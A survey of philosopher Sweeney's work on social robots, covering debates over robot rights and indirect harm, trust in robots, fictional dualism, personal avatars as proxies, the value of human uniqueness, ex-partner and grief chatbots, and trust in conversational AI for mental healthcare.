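Some supporters of robot rights are concerned about people rather than robots. Kant held that a man who shoots a dog because it is too old to work does the dog no wrong but damages his own humanity, since anyone who is cruel to animals becomes hard towards people as well. Darling extends this reasoning to robots, citing American laws on reporting abuse, which recognise that cruelty to animals and cruelty to children often go together. David Levy adds that children who see their parents scream at a robot may conclude that it is acceptable to treat people the same way.

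In *Why Indirect Harms do not Support Social Robot Rights*, Sweeney (2022) replies that the link between abusing animals and abusing children is only a correlation. Aggressive people may do both without one causing the other. Extending the argument from animals to robots is even harder to justify, because people believe that a dog yelps out of pain but do not believe this of a robot. We also do not expect children who see a parent hit a crashed laptop to conclude that hitting people is fine.

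She then compares robots with violent video games. The sociologist Karen Sternheimer counted almost 200 media articles that linked such games to school shootings in the United States. Sweeney calls the causal claims "hopelessly weak" and cites research showing that adolescents who play video games tend to have good mental health and be closer to their families. She treats this as evidence that games help adolescents develop, but it is also a correlation, so she is applying a looser standard than she applied to Darling.

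Two further arguments concern watching violence and practising it. Sweeney argues that if the distress of onlookers justified a ban on hurting robots, it would also justify a ban on boxing, which we let children watch on television. She also argues that someone who learned to fight against a robot would find a human opponent, with warm skin, sweat and blood, very different. She concedes that future robots may feel just like people to the touch, but thinks that attacking something you believe cannot suffer would still not prepare you emotionally for hurting someone who can. She allows that we can disapprove of hurting robots without legislating against it, just as it is legal, but not good parenting, to teach a child to sacrifice all her teddies in a ceremony.

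In two footnotes, Sweeney limits her claims to present circumstances, in which people generally do not believe that social robots feel pain. If we came to believe that future robots might feel pain, we would have to reassess the case for rights. She acknowledges that some philosophers already challenge the present consensus. Danaher, for example, argues that robots can have significant moral status if they behave equivalently to beings that have it. Because Sweeney's caveat, as she words it, depends on what people believe, a widespread but mistaken belief in robot pain would also undermine her argument about the effects of cruelty.

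### Flattery's defence

Flattery defends the Kantian argument, assuming that robots feel nothing. If treating lifelike robots badly makes us more likely to treat people badly, and we ought to avoid whatever has that effect, then we ought to avoid treating such robots badly. He thinks this also gives us some reason to protect these robots by law, for the sake of human beings.

Flattery answers Sweeney's point about belief by arguing that our moral reactions are not very sensitive to our beliefs. When Boston Dynamics released a video in 2015 of an employee kicking its robot dog Spot, many viewers were uncomfortable or angry, although nobody thought Spot could suffer. He also cites experiments by Christoph Bartneck and colleagues, in which people were more reluctant to strike or switch off robots that simulated intelligence and emotion. If lifelike behaviour triggers these reactions regardless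 of what we believe, people who repeatedly override them with robots may come to feel them less strongly towards human beings.

Flattery replies that ethical constraints prevent researchers from running the experiments that would settle whether video games cause serious violence. In 2020 the American Psychological Association linked violent games to increased aggression and reduced empathy. Flattery considers cruelty to animals a better comparison than video games because robots, like animals, have bodies. Even if an underlying trait explains why some people abuse both animals and humans, abusing animals could strengthen that trait.

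Flattery's examples do not by themselves count against Sweeney, because her theory starts from the fact that people feel for robots they know are machines. He also needs to show that overriding the feeling weakens it and that this change carries over to people, but he acknowledges that he knows of no study linking bad treatment of robots to bad treatment of humans. Sweeney's evidence that habits stay separate is also thin. She cites Hiniker and colleagues (2021), who found that children did not appear to use conversational techniques learned with artificial agents when talking to people, but conversational techniques are very different from violence.

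Because there is so little evidence, much depends on who has to prove their case. Sweeney thinks a government needs good evidence of harm before it restricts people's freedom. Susan Anderson, whom Flattery quotes, would require people to treat robots respectfully if there were "any chance" that doing otherwise would make them behave worse towards each other.

Flattery's own reservation is that if lifelike robots endanger our treatment of one another, the simplest precaution is to build fewer of them. He therefore proposes that designers minimise the appearance of sentience unless they have a good reason not to, such as a medical use. This proposal is close to Bryson's position in practice, and would discourage many of the engaging robots that Sweeney wants people to enjoy.

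### Trusting a machine

Care robots are of limited use if people do not trust them, yet philosophers usually distinguish trust from reliance in a way that rules out trusting objects. We rely on a ladder, but we do not feel betrayed if it breaks. In *Trusting social robots*, Sweeney (2022) argues that people do trust robots. Her sources include a study by de Graaf and colleagues of adults over 50 who lived with a rabbit-like robot. One participant told the robot that her son was coming and would have to take priority, and another said, "I only trusted it when it believed me."

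Coeckelbergh explains such trust by how robots appear to us, since a robot that plays its part well in social life seems trustworthy. Sweeney accepts this explanation but doubts that appearances are enough to justify the trust. Friendly behaviour is normally evidence of a cooperative attitude in a person, but not in a robot. Jonathan Tallant gives the example of Wiley, a five-year-old who wrongly trusts his blackboard because his sister has tricked him into believing that it is communicating with him.

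Sweeney replies that robot users differ from Wiley because they know, at some level, that they are going along with a pretence. Since they do not take the robot's manner as evidence of goodwill, its lack of goodwill need not undermine their trust. But they must judge separately whether the robot is a reliable product. A critic could say that this makes the robot like the ladder, except that it has a pleasant character. Sweeney applied the same model to conversational AI in mental healthcare in 2026.

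### The book and later papers

Sweeney developed the theory at length in *Social Robots: A Fictional Dualism Model*, which Rowman & Littlefield published in 2023. In its description of the book, the publisher highlights the conditions for trusting robots and a way of telling robots apart as distinct persons even when they share a "collective mind" as two applications. Presumably two robots that run on one system can still be different characters to the people who live with them.

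Two of the philosophers Sweeney argues against endorsed her book. Nyholm called its theory "compelling" and the idea that social robots are embodied fictional characters "intriguing", while Coeckelbergh recommended the book to everyone interested in the ethics of robotics and AI. Neither man said that she had changed his mind, and the endorsements are weak evidence of the book's critical reception because publishers use endorsements to sell books.

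In a footnote to the 2021 article, Sweeney left open whether someone who deliberately "kills" a family's beloved robot has merely damaged property. She took up the subject in *Could the Destruction of a Beloved Robot Be Considered a Hate Crime?*, which the University of Aberdeen lists among her later papers. She also contributed a chapter on the moral status of robots to the collection *Wittgenstein and Artificial Intelligence*. In *Two Disrupters to Arguments from Analogy for Robot Rights* (2024), she returned to arguments for robot rights that compare robots with other beings. The two disrupters are uniqueness, which is also a theme of her work on avatars, and completeness.

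## Avatars of real people and current work (2023–2026)

Since 2023, Sweeney has worked mainly on systems that can misrepresent a real person, which a Roomba's character cannot do because its owner invents it. A personal avatar is a digital system built to represent or replicate a particular individual, living or dead. Sweeney (2025) explains in *Persons, Unique Value and Avatars* that developers can train one on a person's messages, photographs and recordings, and that it can then talk and act like that person without anyone controlling it. It may appear as a hologram, a face on a video call or only text. One of her examples is Digi Dan, a chatbot trained on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Lil Miquela, a computer-generated "virtual fashion icon", is not a personal avatar because she represents no real person.

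According to Nautilus' *Creating Fake People is a Terrible Idea* (2026), the company Tavus has announced Griffin, an avatar system that is supposedly the first to pass a video Turing test, meaning that people who talk to it cannot tell it from a human.

### Acting for someone else

Sweeney (2023), in *Avatars as Proxies*, asks who is responsible when an avatar acts on a person's behalf. She takes her definition of a proxy from the philosopher Luciano Floridi. A full proxy both *stands for* someone, as a name or a portrait does, and *stands in for* them by acting in their place. The word "cup" only stands for a cup, since you cannot drink from it, while oat milk only stands in for cow's milk, since it does not represent it. Only a full proxy's actions count as those of the person it represents.

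| System | Stands for a real person? | Stands in for that person? |
|---|---|---|
| Memoji, a cartoon face designed to look like its user | Yes | No |
| Chatbot built from interviews with a man who has since died | Yes | Not normally |
| Player's character in a video game | Not fully | Yes |
| Avatar that keeps learning from a living person and acts alone | Yes | Yes |

In 2023, Sweeney thought an acceptable avatar of the last kind was perhaps still some way off. But she warned that a system can become a full proxy without anyone deciding it should, because its status depends partly on how people treat it. In "Be Right Back", an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, a bereaved woman only sometimes accepts an android copy of her partner as a stand-in for him.

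Her account of responsibility starts with human proxies. Suppose Bill cannot attend a council meeting, so he sends John to vote for him. Bill is responsible for John's vote, but not for a fight that John starts at the meeting, because the arrangement covers only the vote. If news breaks just before the vote that Bill's preferred candidate is a fraud, John has to act without knowing what Bill would want, which Sweeney calls an epistemic gap. People usually fill such gaps with common sense. For example, someone deciding whether a friend would have left her body to science can weigh the friend's willingness to donate organs against her wish for a traditional funeral.

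An avatar would probably have to rely on automated decision-making, which already has a poor record in areas such as loans and recruitment. When those systems cause harm, it is often hard to know whom to blame. With an avatar proxy, it is too easy to blame the person the avatar represents, because that person is already identified. Sweeney suggests that some employers might encourage staff to use avatars so that there is an employee to blame when something goes wrong.

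In her view, more detailed instructions would not solve the problem, because nobody can foresee every situation. An avatar that did nothing whenever it was unsure would be of little use, and doing nothing can also cause harm.

Even complete information about a person may not be enough to fill some gaps. In the Nautilus essay, the neuroscientist Anil Seth recalls a company that wanted AI to generate Holocaust survivors' answers to questions its recorded interviews did not cover. He points out that nobody could be sure a survivor would have given the generated answer, and that it makes no sense to ask what Henry VIII would have thought of Netflix.

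Sweeney sees no reason to doubt that people would hold someone responsible for an avatar's mistake. Even if we compared the avatar to an employee, the law makes employers answer for what their employees do. This comparison supports legal liability better than it supports moral blame, since an employer can owe compensation for something they neither did nor wanted. Sweeney's account also suggests a way to limit the risk. If a proxy's authority depends on consent and recognition, people could accept avatars for narrow tasks only, as the council accepts John only for the vote.

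Sweeney defines a proxy as distinct from the person it represents. Patrone (2024), in *The Virtual as Personal*, argues instead that persons extend into the virtual world, though Patrone thinks it absurd to say that we are strictly identical to our avatars. The argument uses four-dimensionalism, the theory that objects have parts in time as well as in space, much as a football match has two halves. On this approach, digital counterparts consist of virtual temporal parts.

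Patrone cites Sweeney among writers who think that responsibility for what we do online can justify extending personhood to digital selves. This reading of her article is doubtful, because the epistemic gap arises only if the avatar and the person responsible for it are distinct. Patrone's view is also more plausible for a game character that the player controls directly than for an avatar that acts on its own and may do something its owner would never have done.

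Sweeney has since written a chapter called *Personal Avatars and Personal Autonomy* for the collection *Reconfiguring Human Autonomy*.

### Could a replica make a person less valuable?

In 2024, John Danaher and Sven Nyholm asked whether digital duplicates could make people less valuable by making them less scarce. On their account, people are intrinsically scarce because each has unique properties, and instrumentally scarce because each can achieve only so much in a lifetime. They concluded that duplicates might reduce instrumental scarcity to some extent but would not affect intrinsic scarcity.

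In *Avatars and the value of human uniqueness* (2024), Sweeney replied that avatars cannot make people less scarce. A thing becomes less scarce only when there is more of it, and we do not regard an avatar as another instance of the person. If the avatar is not the person, its actions are not the person's actions, so it does not increase what the person can achieve. *There is No Scarcity Problem* (2024), another short reply in the same journal, also found no support for Danaher and Nyholm's thesis.

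Sweeney's point about actions is hard to reconcile with her article on proxies, in which an avatar's actions can count as our own. She could answer that we may be responsible for an action we did not perform. Even so, scarcity also matters to the people who want something from us. If ten avatars of one lecturer teach ten classes and the students are satisfied, the lecturer's teaching has become less scarce, although she taught none of them herself.

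Sweeney gave a fuller account of uniqueness in *Persons, Unique Value and Avatars*, versions of which she had presented at workshops in Munich and Bucharest. It uses a thought experiment by the philosopher Christopher Grau, in which a close friend moves permanently to another planet and an exact replica, with all her memories, takes over her life here. Most of us would feel that we had lost something. Sweeney infers that the value of a unique person cannot come from a set of properties that a replica could share. Being different from everyone else does not explain that value either, since every snowflake is different and we do not value any of them more for that.

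For a better explanation she turns to Gwen Bradford's work on irreplaceable objects. The piano on which Glenn Gould practised may be physically identical to others, but no new piano can acquire its history. Sweeney applies this to people and proposes that something has unique value if it meets three conditions:

1. It has a unique set of relational properties, such as having been present at particular events with particular people.
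2. At least one of these properties can no longer come about in anything else.
3. The properties that cannot come about again have social value.

Her coffee mug fails the last condition because nobody cares that it came off a production line at an unrepeatable moment. People do care about their history with one another. If Beatrice once touched Axel's hand, her avatar might seem to remember the touch and could touch his hand today, but the avatar was not there at the time.

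Avatars therefore cannot stop anyone from being unique, but they could change what people value. People who get used to avatars of their teachers, therapists and dead partners may come to think it sentimental to care whether the real person was there. They may even stop keeping track of whether they were with the person or the avatar, as office workers stop keeping track of which sheet is the original once everyone accepts photocopies.

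Bradford thinks that persons must be *necessarily* irreplaceable, whereas on Sweeney's account they are irreplaceable only because of their particular histories and current social attitudes. Sweeney accepts this. She argues that only intrinsic properties could make someone necessarily unique, and a replica could in principle copy those.

The idea that social attitudes settle the matter is harder to accept. If people in the future did not mind when replicas replaced their friends, we might want to say that they were failing to see their friends' value. But on Sweeney's account, the part of that value that depends on uniqueness would have disappeared. This problem is limited because she thinks uniqueness accounts for only some of a person's value.

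She also accepts that an avatar could come to matter more to someone than the person it represents. If your avatar deals with your colleague Stephan every day, laughing at his jokes and helping him with a presentation, he shares that history with the avatar, not with you.

### Break-ups, terminal illness and dementia

In the two-page article *The ethics of ex-bots*, Sweeney (2023) imagined people continuing a relationship with a chatbot or avatar of a partner who had left them. She argued that such a product could plausibly reach the market and would harm both the user and the ex-partner. She also thought it would plausibly be abusive towards an ex-partner who had not consented.

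Such products existed by 2026, when Zhang (2026), in *China trend of AI replicas of exes sparks debates about emotional cheating*, reported on young people who upload chat logs, photos and social media posts to create replicas of their exes with a software package called Ex-partner.skill. The software developed from a tool for preserving employees' knowledge at work. Some people paid 25 to 45 yuan (about four to seven US dollars) to have it installed.

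Several users reported benefits. One could finally say things that had gone unsaid, and another realised that their former partner was less ideal than they had remembered. A third uploaded thousands of messages, went through a second break-up with the replica and found it easier to move on. But a marriage consultant warned that attachment to a replica could interfere with a new relationship.

A few such stories cannot show how the software affects most users, but they are some evidence that it does not always harm them. Sweeney's objection on behalf of the absent partner does not depend on how the user feels. A lawyer told Zhang that using an ex-partner's messages or posts without consent could violate personal information laws.

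Consent to an avatar is easier to obtain from someone who is dying but can still discuss the idea. *Creating durable biographies in palliative care* (Sweeney, 2025) explores the benefits and harms of avatars of people in palliative care. A discussion with a bereavement support worker at The Archie Foundation, a Scottish children's charity, prompted the paper. "Durable biography" probably alludes to the sociologist Tony Walter, who argued that mourners need to construct a lasting account of the dead person that they can live with.

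The paper builds on a debate about "continuing bond" chatbots, which represent people who have died. In the abstract on PhilPeople, Sweeney says these chatbots are seen either as a useful way for the bereaved to talk to a representation of the person or as an unhealthy obstacle to moving on. *Digital Doppelgängers, Human Relationships, and Practical Identity* gives an example of the possible benefit. A teenager who loses her father may eventually forget how it felt to have his guidance, and an avatar with his jokes and manner of speaking could remind her. The same paper reports the philosopher Michael Cholbi's objection that photographs, videos and letters already do this, and more vividly.

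Manevich and Haber (2026), in *Non-death loss and GenAI*, describe a small body of research on bots of the dead, which offers some evidence on both sides. In one study, bereaved users found the bots a safe place to express their feelings and regarded them as a temporary supplement to human company. In another, people who wanted to keep up a digital bond with the dead had more severe symptoms of prolonged grief about five months later. The second finding does not show that bots prolong grief, since the people who are struggling most may also want such a bond most.

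People also grieve for those who are still alive, for example when a parent develops dementia. Sweeney's three-page article *The Role of Avatars in Non-death Related Grief* (2025) took up this subject. In April 2026, Manevich and Haber presented what they believed to be the first ethical framework for using chatbots in grief for the living. They imagine a chatbot that simulates someone with dementia as they were before the illness. It might help relatives, who often struggle to keep a stable picture of that earlier person. But relatives might also come to prefer the chatbot to the person who still needs their company, and the patient may no longer be able to consent.

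Sweeney has mentioned two other uses in care. Elderly care home residents might respond better to medication reminders from an avatar of a relative than from an anonymous chatbot. An avatar of a patient who has lost the capacity to decide might also help others work out what the patient would have chosen. The epistemic gap is especially serious in the second case, because nobody can ask the patient whether the avatar is right.

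### Recent publications and the next book

*Beyond Deepfakes*, a preprint that the University of Aberdeen lists among Sweeney's publications, presents an "international ethical consensus" on digital duplicates. The title defines these as AI simulations of real people, so they are much the same as her personal avatars. Like the 2021 commentary on the AI Act, the preprint is a collective document and therefore weak evidence of Sweeney's own views.

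In May 2026, Sweeney returned to fictional dualism in *Trusting Conversational Artificial Intelligence in Mental Healthcare Provision*, a three-page commentary in the *American Journal of Bioethics*. As its subtitle indicates, she applies the model she developed for robots to conversational AI. By the reasoning of her 2022 article on trust, a patient could confide in a chatbot without believing that it cares, but would need independent reason to think its advice is safe.

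A person in distress may find that hard to judge. The problem already affects many people. According to Manevich and Haber, general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are rapidly becoming some of the world's largest de facto providers of mental health support.

Sweeney's page at the University of Aberdeen now describes her as a philosopher working on "digital persons and the ethics of emerging technologies". She studies how artificial agents acquire individuality, irreplaceable value and social standing. Her undergraduate courses are *Philosophy of Virtual Worlds*, *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* and *Persons and the Self*, and she teaches master's students about the legal and ethical implications of AI. She is accepting doctoral students in philosophy and AI.

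She is also writing a book for Bloomsbury, though the university gives no title or date. The book is about what people should do when a new technology threatens their own values or livelihood but they can see that it will substantially benefit others. For example, a translator might lose her income to software that lets millions read books they could not read before.
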